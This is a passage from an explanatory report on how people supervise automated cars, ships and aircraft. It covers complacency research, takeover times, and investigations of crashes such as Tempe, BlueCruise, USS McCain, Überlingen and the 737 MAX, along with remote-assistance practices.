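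Later research supports some of Bainbridge's predictions about skill more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft reasonably well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A short session of hand-flying might therefore maintain scanning and handling skills, which need practice less than those mental tasks do.

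### How many failures people miss

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on monitoring. Volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while software dealt with engine faults. They were supposed to catch any fault the software missed.

For some volunteers, the software was equally reliable throughout, handling either 14 of every 16 faults or 9 of every 16. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Volunteers with constant reliability caught only 33 per cent of the faults that the software missed, whereas those with changing reliability caught 82 per cent. Constant reliability seems to have led people to stop checking, even when the software missed almost half the faults.

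In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the engine display, and they caught nearly all the missed faults. The poor results therefore came from how people divided their attention between tasks, not from an inability to see the faults. Like these volunteers, a driver supervising a car has only one job, but the driver can add a second at any moment by picking up a phone.

The volunteers were not professional pilots, and their software failed far more often than any product on sale would. These differences don't make the result reassuring for cars, because most drivers have no training in monitoring and may go months without seeing a serious failure.

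### The dispute over degree of automation

If people stop checking reliable software, then the more work it does, the worse they might cope when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this by analysing 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, which supporters of automation levels rely on. As the degree of automation rose, people's routine performance improved and their workload fell, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses were most likely once software moved from analysing information to selecting a decision.

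Jamieson and Skraaning had already objected that most of these experiments used students. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. They concluded that designers of complex systems should not assume it exists.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. They objected to the kind of automation it used and how it assessed awareness, and pointed out that it did not measure routine performance. They also thought it might have included too few operators to detect a real difference, and that the operators' own ratings partly supported the lumberjack effect.

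The reply keeps the question open for nuclear plants. Failing to find an effect in a small group of experts is weak evidence that there is none, but nobody has shown that the effect carries over to them either. The objection about students matters much less for cars, because motorists aren't licensed to supervise automation and don't practise failures in a simulator. In this respect they resemble the students more than the reactor operators.

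### First reaction and steady control

After noticing a failure or hearing an alarm, a person still needs time to take over. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alarm or hazard to the driver's first braking or steering. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of this kind in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds.

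Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were quicker if the situation was urgent, if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, or if the alert used sound or vibration. People partly adjust their speed to the time available, so 2.7 seconds is not a fixed human limit. It may also be too low for ordinary driving, because people in an experiment expect something to happen. An average also gives little information about the slowest drivers, who need the most attention in a safety case.

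Hawkins and colleagues' much longer figure of around 35 seconds differs from the others because it measures how long a driver takes to stabilise a car's steering. It almost certainly comes from a driving-simulator experiment at the University of Leeds, described in *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014). The automation switched off at regular intervals in one condition, and after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time in the other. The *Literature Review of Handover Issues* from Venturer, a British driverless-car project, reports that drivers at 70 miles an hour needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering in both conditions.

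Drivers did, however, keep their eyes on the road ahead more consistently when the switch-off was predictable, and after about 10 seconds they steered more steadily than drivers in the other group. Drivers whom the system had detected looking away kept glancing around for some time.

At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 31 metres every second. After the alarm, it covers about 85 metres before an average driver first reacts, and more than a kilometre before the steering settles. If the driver brakes firmly, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, the car needs another 70 metres to stop. An average driver could therefore just about stop for an obstacle that was 155 metres ahead when the alarm went off. A driver who took 6 seconds to react would need about 260 metres.

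Which figure matters depends on what the driver has to do. A car that wanders a little in its lane for half a minute is usually not in danger on a straight, quiet road. The longer time matters more where a motorway narrows through roadworks beside a line of lorries. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond before the car starts to stop itself. That is plenty for most first reactions in the 129 studies, but far less time than the Leeds drivers needed to steer steadily.

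All these times apply only when the driver knows a takeover is necessary. Merat and Louw describe a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. In one drive, people had to read road signs while the car drove itself. In another, they also did a visual puzzle on a screen near the gear lever. With the puzzle, they took longer to regain control and left their lane more often. Their eyes moved erratically after the failure, perhaps because they were looking from the road to the dashboard to check whether the automation was still on. This uncertainty can lead to mode confusion.

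### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also shows that Uber had given her a job the software could have partly done, without providing most of what she needed to do it.

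The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was going 44 miles an hour. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing, although Uber's operators sometimes encountered them and its training covered them. The software did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

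Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before acting if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking too abruptly. Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for hazards that did not exist, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software braked within its limits if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It was not allowed to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

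In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The average driver in the 129 studies would have needed another 2.5 seconds to react.

The car, a Volvo, also had its own factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. In the simulations, its braking avoided her in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked ideally, but Thatcham Research, a British safety organisation, reached a similar result with a real car and a dummy.

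That left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. Until about five months earlier, two people had shared this work. Uber expected her to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not because the software had misclassified something.

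She had little way to tell these cases apart except by looking at the road. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, and in the minutes before the crash it showed nothing that needed her attention. Nothing in the car showed her that its software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, or that it had begun to hold back the brakes. On the road, she could have seen a woman with a bicycle under street lights. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

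An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg's life. But the margin was narrow, and even such an operator might reasonably have waited a second to see whether the car would brake by itself. The operator in the car had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times, and that evening she had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. The NTSB observes that operators become more complacent as automation improves. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video.

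Uber's later changes suggest that much of this was avoidable. It altered its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and it stopped holding back the brakes in emergencies. It also restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, in which case the operator would not have needed to do anything.

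### Hands-free driving and Ford BlueCruise

Millions of motorists now supervise software much as the operator in Tempe did. Their cars steer and control their speed at level 2, so the driver must watch the road throughout, even though some systems allow hands-free driving on mapped motorways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise that happened within eight days of each other in 2024. In both crashes, neither the car nor the person at the wheel braked. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles an hour hit a stationary car and killed the stationary car's driver. In Philadelphia, another Ford travelling at about 72 in a 45-mile-an-hour work zone hit two stationary cars and killed the drivers of both.

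The cars' software was poorly suited to this hazard. Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because a sign or bridge can register as a stopped car, and braking for it could endanger the traffic behind. Emergency braking, a separate system, remained on, but Ford told investigators it would not expect such systems to respond confidently to a stationary car at night at that speed. The driver therefore had to spot the rare stopped car. Ford's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not specifically mention the 65-mile-an-hour limit.

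As in Tempe, engineers had limited the software's response to avoid false alarms and relied on a person to handle real emergencies. Ford's system at least monitored the driver, using a camera on the steering column to track their gaze and alerting them after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. But a forward glance of only 0.2 seconds reset the timer, so in principle a driver could look at the road about 4 per cent of the time and never receive an alert.

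The system classified the San Antonio driver as attentive even though he spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen, where the car would have shown his route to a charging station. He looked at the road three times in those five seconds, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds, and had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash.

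The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The camera faced her from below the wheel's upper rim and could not capture anything between the rim and the windscreen. When investigators put another person in the same position, the system recorded each look at the phone as a look at the road. Ford had not designed the system to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

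A Ford spokesperson said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. But the design left a distracted driver to deal with a hazard that the software was likely to miss.

Research suggests that these two drivers were not unusual in letting their attention slip. The NTSB cites several road studies in which drivers looked away for longer, or did more with phones and screens, when a level 2 system was on. Drivers using one carmaker's newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, did this considerably more than drivers using its older one. In another study, drivers whose system required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. In a survey of owners of three makes, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent by make.

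These studies don't measure how many crashes inattention causes, and crash reports can't yet show it either. American carmakers must report certain level 2 crashes to the safety regulator, but many companies may never learn of them. Tesla, whose cars send crash data automatically, accounts for about 85 per cent of all reports since 2021. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from a post on an owners' forum.

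### What has been shown to help

Better driver monitoring has the most official support of any remedy. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, rewards systems that warn drivers who look away for 3 seconds. The systems must also respond when short glances add up to 10 seconds within any 30, and only a look of at least 2 seconds at the road resets that count. A system that met these rules should have recognised the San Antonio driver as distracted. It is less certain that another warning would have saved the other driver's life, because the San Antonio driver had already received one 8 seconds before the crash and gone back to the screen.

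Cameras are still better than older methods, which infer attention from the slight force of a hand on the steering wheel. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver had the automation on for 37 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The European Union has required gaze-based distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent rule, although the NTSB has recommended one.

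A driver can also watch the road and still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable car on a test track, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After about half an hour, the car approached an obstacle that it would not avoid, such as a stationary vehicle. Of the 76, 21 hit it while looking straight at it, so a gaze camera would have classed them as attentive. Many of them apparently crashed because they expected the car to respond, even though the experimenters had told them about the system's limits beforehand.

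This result favours designs that give the driver something to do. Some cars share the steering with the driver and hold the centre of the lane less precisely, so the driver feels the imperfection and stays involved. The NTSB accepts that this improves engagement but gives no figure for the improvement. The method works only when the driver's hands are on the wheel.

Handing the whole task back to people from time to time also has experimental support. In a study that Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy published in 1996, people took over an automated engine-monitoring task for 10 minutes in the middle of a session. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over. Bainbridge had already suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift. She also warned against making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because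 they would stop trusting it. That makes the jump from 33 to 82 per cent in the 1993 experiment hard to use in a product, because it came from letting reliability fall.

Automatic emergency braking has the clearest benefit in real crashes. A partnership of carmakers and the American safety regulator estimated in 2022 that it and collision warnings together reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49 per cent. That figure comes from everyday driving, mostly without level 2 automation, and the system did not help in San Antonio or Philadelphia. A newer federal standard covers stationary cars at higher speeds and at night. But drivers of the Fords in both crashes could switch emergency braking off and still use BlueCruise, which would remove a protection when their attention was likely to be poor. The NTSB wants Ford to prevent this in new cars.

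Bainbridge thought people could handle some fairly fast failures if they practised the response on a realistic simulator until it was automatic. She expected the most reliable systems to need the most investment in training. Airlines pay for such practice, but carmakers do not provide it to their customers. She wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, for failures that leave only seconds to react. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

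## What happens when control passes or authority is unclear?

A person can take over quickly and still make a system less safe, because the person and the software may operate on different assumptions about who has control or who should have it. These mismatches have contributed to fatal accidents at sea and in the air.

### York's four states

Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to draw a transition model of the states an autonomous system can be in and the ways it can move between them. Their general version has four states, defined by whether the system is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its operating domain, and 12 possible transitions. The table summarises the risk of each transition.

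| From | To autonomous, inside | To autonomous, outside | To non-autonomous, inside | To non-autonomous, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, inside | – | Increased risk | Safe if handover works in time | Safe if handover works in time |
| Autonomous, outside | Lower risk | – | Lower risk | Lower risk |
| Non-autonomous, inside | Normal | Should never happen | – | Safe |
| Non-autonomous, outside | Normal | Should never happen | Safe | – |

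Software takes control outside its domain in both of the transitions that should never happen. A flash flood can put a car outside its domain while the software is already driving, and the software must then handle it. But software that starts driving in a flood has made an error in detecting or processing where it is.

Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a ship that can navigate by itself only where the channel leaves it enough room. If the width varies, the software may have to engage and disengage repeatedly. Suppose the software needs a width of at least 400 metres, and the ship passes through four two-kilometre stretches with widths of 500, 380, 450 and 350 metres. At 10 knots, each stretch takes about six and a half minutes. The crew would get control in the second stretch, lose it in the third and get it back in the fourth.

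If the software keeps steering into the 380-metre stretch, it is operating where nobody has shown it to be safe. If it hands over early, in the 500-metre stretch, the ship is still inside its domain and appears to be in little danger, according to the table. But the crew may not expect a handover in a wide channel, and may not be able to take control. Hawkins and colleagues suggest choosing a route with wider channels. The software could also use the charted widths to warn the crew ten minutes ahead, and leave them in control through the short 450-metre stretch.

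### What each side takes to be true

The four states leave out the crew's belief about who is steering and the software's record of it, either of which can be wrong. Adding both divides each state into four, making 16 in total. The crew's belief and the software's record are both correct in only four of these.

If the software has released the rudder but the officer thinks the software is still steering, nobody is steering the ship. An officer can also wrongly believe the ship is in manual control and turn the wheel while the software is still steering. The software then treats the turn as a disturbance and corrects it, and the officer may conclude that the rudder is faulty.

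Larger crews make these errors harder to spot. Frizell and Weir point out that an operator called to help a failed system may first have to work out where and how they are needed. They also describe a case in which designers automate two team members' jobs and leave one operator to monitor both. This creates a supervisory role that the designers may not have noticed, particularly if they misjudged where the automated task ends.

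### The destroyer that never lost its steering

Early on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. The helmsman was controlling both the rudder and the engines. The commanding officer saw him struggling and ordered a sailor at the next console, the lee helm, to take over the engines, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*.

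At 05:20:39, while transferring the engine controls to the lee helm, the crew accidentally transferred the steering there too. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right against the current. The rudder now moved to centre and the ship began to turn left. He reported that he had lost steering, but the sailor beside him at the lee helm had control of it, apparently without realising.

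The crew's responses made the turn worse. The commanding officer ordered the ship to slow, but the crew had also accidentally unlinked the two throttles, so only the left engine slowed. Sailors at a backup station in the stern then took over steering, unaware that their station's rudder was already set 33 degrees to the left. Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* reports that control went back and forth between the bridge and the stern over 26 seconds. The bridge crew turned the rudder to the right less than a minute before the collision, which killed 10 sailors and injured 48.

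The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) concluded that steering was available the whole time. The system was in a backup mode that let one console take over steering without confirmation at the other. A large red button would have returned steering to the helm, but the crew thought it sent control to the stern, and nobody pressed it.

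The NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's weak oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures. It also found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, and the Navy decided to return to mechanical controls. Fatigue probably contributed, since the 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24.

People were at every station on the McCain, but an autopilot at the second console could have caused the same confusion. If one side had to offer control and the other had to accept it, steering would probably have stayed at the helm. Such a system would still need a way to transfer control without agreement when one side cannot respond. The red button allowed this kind of transfer, but it did not help because the crew misunderstood it.

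### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines passenger Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and gives pilots coordinated orders so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

The only controller on duty in Zurich was moving between two screens ten feet apart and noticed the danger late. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, he told the Tupolev to descend at 21:34:49. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended. Thirteen seconds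 before the collision, the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending, but the controller was busy at the other screen. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Both crews followed the procedures they had learned. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first, while DHL's manual followed American guidance to obey TCAS. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also instructed pilots to obey TCAS over a controller. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, lists these contradictory rules among the causes.

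The collision probably wouldn't have happened if both crews had used the same rule, whether that was to obey TCAS or to obey the controller. TCAS would have moved the aircraft apart. Under the controller's instructions, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev, which was at 34,890 feet when they collided, would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

TCAS is still the better choice in the last half-minute, because it coordinates both aircraft without waiting for a busy controller. International rules have given it priority since November 2003. Regulators had already had a warning in January 2001, when a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend while TCAS was telling it to climb. The other aircraft was following a TCAS instruction to descend. The pilots saw each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden manoeuvre seriously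 injured nine people.

Engineers changed the software as well as the rule. Over Überlingen, when the Tupolev descended, TCAS ordered it to climb faster and the Boeing to descend faster. A version published in 2008 can reverse its orders in more of the cases where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending, so it depends less on both crews obeying.

### Four seconds to diagnose a 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To stop it completely, they had to cut power to the motor it used.

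On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time, but their last corrections were too weak, and the crash killed 189 people. The same fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 and killed 157. That crew apparently cut power to the stabilizer motor that MCAS used, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance. The recorded data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

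Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once. American guidance allowed one second for recognition and three for reaction. The international Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found no studies to support those figures, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet*. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure discovered that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the outcome "catastrophic". ThePrint reports that a Lion Air crew who met the fault the day before the first crash took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to stop it, 55 times the assumed four seconds, even with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

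Boeing's simulator tests made the failure easier to diagnose than it was in flight. The simulator reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other effects of a false sensor reading, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). On the real flights, the false reading also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. Most of the pilots flying the aircraft did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing also failed to examine repeated activations of MCAS, according to Indonesia's final report, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

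Because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly, it classified the hazard as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", either of which would have brought stricter design requirements. Its optimism about the pilots therefore led to weaker safeguards in the software. In the revised design, MCAS cannot operate if the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and it can act only once until the problem is resolved (Shepardson, 2019).

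### The override that hit a motorcyclist

On 19 October 2018, a Waymo car was driving itself through Mountain View, California, with a test driver at the wheel. A car to its left began to move into the Waymo's lane. The test driver took control and steered right, into the path of a motorcyclist who had started to overtake on that side. The collision injured the motorcyclist.

John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, wrote that the software had been tracking the motorcyclist. In Waymo's simulation, the software slowed the car and shifted it slightly within its lane, avoiding both vehicles. Waymo had an interest in this result, and the simulation depends on assumptions about how the other driver would have behaved. But the planned response was simple, and the software was tracking the motorcyclist, whom the driver apparently had not noticed, so this was probably a real case of an unsafe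 override.

In York's model, the car moved from autonomous to non-autonomous operation inside its domain, which should be safe if the handover works in time. The driver had control almost immediately but did not know what was behind the car, so a quick takeover was not enough.

The driver in Mountain View was still doing what companies employ test drivers to do. Test drivers risk a crash like Uber's in Tempe if they wait to see whether the software will react, and one like the Mountain View crash if they act at the first sign of trouble.

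Which risk is greater depends on how good the software is. Suppose an override prevents a crash in 80 of every 100 cases where the software was about to cause one, and causes a crash in 1 of every 100 cases where the software would have coped. With these invented figures, overriding prevents more crashes than it causes only if the software is about to fail in more than 1 of every 81 such situations. As the software improves, a habit of overriding it can therefore start to cause more crashes than it prevents, even if the driver's skill stays the same.

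### Searching for mode confusion

Engineers can look for some of these problems in advance with a technique called model checking. They describe the machine as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and describe the operator's beliefs about it in the same way. A program then follows every possible sequence of events through both descriptions and reports any sequence that makes the two differ.

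For example, suppose a ship's bridge has one button that switches between automatic and manual steering. The software also hands over to the officer, with a chime, whenever the ship enters a narrow stretch. The steering can be automatic or manual, the officer can believe either, and the channel can be wide or narrow, so there are eight combinations. A checker would find this sequence:

1. The ship enters a narrow stretch and the software hands over, but the officer misses the chime. Nobody is steering.
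2. The officer sees how narrow the channel is and presses the button to take control. Because the steering is already manual, the button switches it back to automatic.
3. The officer now believes the steering is manual, while the software is steering in a channel too narrow for it.

The second step is one of the transitions that Hawkins and colleagues say should never happen. Separate buttons for automatic and manual would prevent it, because pressing "manual" would always produce manual steering. The designer might also prevent automatic steering from engaging in a narrow channel. The checker would then find that an officer who presses "automatic" and doesn't notice that it failed to engage will let go of the wheel, again leaving nobody steering.

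The computer scientist John Rushby applied the technique in 2002 to a known problem with the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. Pilots set an altitude and expected the aircraft to level off there. If they adjusted the rate of climb after the autopilot had begun to level off, the autopilot dropped the target altitude and the aircraft kept climbing. Rushby's checker found this sequence automatically from a description of the autopilot and a simple description of what pilots expected.

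The results of model checking depend on how well engineers describe the operator's beliefs, which they usually take from training material or experts. A model based on the McCain's manuals would have left out the crew's mistaken idea about the red button, unless somebody had asked the crew what the button did. Model checking also shows that a confusion is possible without showing how often it will happen. In its basic form, it does not represent elapsed time, so it could reveal that MCAS can activate repeatedly, but not whether pilots have time to work out why.

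Models that track each crew member's beliefs about where control is quickly become very large. If steering can be at the helm, the lee helm or the stern, and each of 14 people on the bridge can believe it is at any of the three, there are about 14 million combinations of actual location and beliefs. Adding two throttles, each of which can be at the helm or the lee helm, and everyone's beliefs about both multiplies the total by about a billion. Engineers therefore have to decide whose beliefs to leave out, and they may leave out the belief that matters.

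### Who should prevail

Even when everyone knows who has control, designers need a rule for disagreements between the person and the software. Each of the four basic rules allows a different kind of failure.

| Who prevails | Failure it permits |
|---|---|
| Always the person | Someone who misreads the situation overrides software that is behaving safely |
| Always the software | A false sensor reading defeats a person who can tell that it is false |
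| Depends on the hazard | Two hazards call for opposite actions, or the parties use different priorities |
| Depends on the time left | The software misjudges the time, or interrupts a correct response already under way |

Always letting the person prevail is easy to learn and leaves no doubt about who has authority. But it allows overrides like the one that injured the motorcyclist in Mountain View. A designer can reduce this risk without taking authority away. For instance, the steering wheel could stiffen when a driver turns towards an occupied lane, but still give way to a firm push. This would warn the driver that something was there and still let them avoid a worse danger ahead.

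Software that always overrides a person suits dangers that the person cannot perceive or respond to, such as a pilot's own loss of consciousness. Pilots of the 737 MAX could override MCAS by cutting the power, but for those who did not know to do so, MCAS came close to having final control. The FAA (2022) treats the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the tail as separate safety issues. They form a useful checklist for any software that can overrule a person: how many sensors must agree, how often the software may act, and how much control it may take. Each limit also reduces protection. For example, software that stops acting when its sensors disagree gives no protection if the danger is real.

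Aviation now uses a hazard-based rule for avoiding collisions. Eurocontrol says in FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* that orders from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. The rule works because the list of priorities is short and every crew is supposed to learn the same one. A list for city driving would be much longer, and braking for a child could conflict with avoiding the lorry behind.

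The F-16's automatic pull-up system leaves the pilot in control until the point by which an alert pilot would have acted. This works if engineers can estimate both how long a competent pilot needs to act and how long the software's manoeuvre takes. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as Boeing's was when it assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond within four seconds.

It is probably best to use a rule that combines hazard and time for fast, well-understood dangers, and to let the person prevail in everything else. The rule also has to be the same for everyone involved. Two driverless cars from different companies could each follow a sensible rule and still swerve into the same gap, and neither company could prevent this by improving only its own rule.

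## Does asking a remote person for an answer make the system safer?

Driverless cars contact remote staff mainly to keep moving. SAE International defines the purpose of remote assistance as helping a vehicle continue its trip when its software cannot handle a situation. A correct answer mostly saves time if the car has already stopped somewhere safe, but a wrong answer can set the car moving when it should stay put, as happened in Austin.

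Remote staff add more to safety after a crash, or when a stopped car is a hazard. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a student, who suffered minor injuries, and stopped in a traffic lane. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Where advice ends and driving begins

Most companies say that their remote staff only give advice. Aurora was one of seven companies that wrote to Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff in early 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the specialists who help Aurora's driverless lorries with the dispatchers who support human lorry drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow a whole flight, whereas its own agents answer single requests.

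A remote person might name an object, approve a manoeuvre, draw a path or turn the wheels, so the boundary between remote assistance and driving is not obvious. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing them by how the vehicle uses the person's input. They divide the vehicle's processing into sensing, planning and acting. If the input goes only into sensing or planning, the software still drives and the person is giving remote assistance, but if it goes straight to the controls, the person is driving.

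The equipment a remote person uses does not determine whether they are driving the car or only assisting it. Suppose a car cannot tell whether a dark patch on the road is a shadow or an object, and a remote person turns a steering wheel to show that they would go round it. If the software treats this as a hint about the patch and steers for itself, the person has only assisted.

One Waymo tool is harder to classify. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, an agent can prompt it to creep onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. In February 2026, Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training and that it has no remote drivers. Under the test Shi and colleagues propose, the tool counts as assistance only if the car's software still plans the movement.

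Shi and colleagues also explain when a remote assistant has to keep watching. While the vehicle stays inside its operating domain, the assistant can approve a manoeuvre and turn to something else. But if the assistant tells the car it can drive through an area where its sensors have detected an object, the software may ignore the object, and nobody can rely on the software to avoid a collision there. The assistant must then watch until the car is through, which makes this kind of advice almost as demanding as driving.

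### From question to action

The companies describe similar procedures. Suppose a car comes up behind a lorry that is unloading in its lane:

1. The software cannot determine whether the lorry is about to move, so it stops the car and sends a request.
2. The company's system passes the request to a free agent. Waymo's system chooses one with a certificate for that kind of question.
3. The agent receives pictures from the car and a question, such as whether to go round. Motional's cars also send a proposed plan.
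4. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row.
5. The software checks the suggestion against what the sensors now register, and rejects or delays it if the path is no longer clear.
6. The car moves off, and the agent takes a request from another car.

The car does not have to wait for the agent. If the lorry drives away, the software can carry on. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

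The remote agent usually accounts for most of the delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and the company told Markey that a complete answer takes "a matter of seconds". If an agent needs five seconds to look and decide, the network round trip adds only about 0.3 seconds. A cyclist riding at 15 miles an hour covers about 35 metres in that time, so the street may have changed before the answer arrives.

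### What the companies disclosed, and what they withheld

Senator Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions to each of the seven companies. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), collects their answers, including some from later correspondence.

| Company | Can a remote person drive the vehicle? | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
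| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 miles an hour | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's staff worry about these delays and cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They found no research that sets a limit for remote assistance. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, which adds roughly 200 milliseconds to a signal's round trip. This is much less than the time an agent needs to understand a picture. Delay matters much more when a person is steering remotely. Tesla is the only company in the table that allows this, and it gave no figure for its delay.

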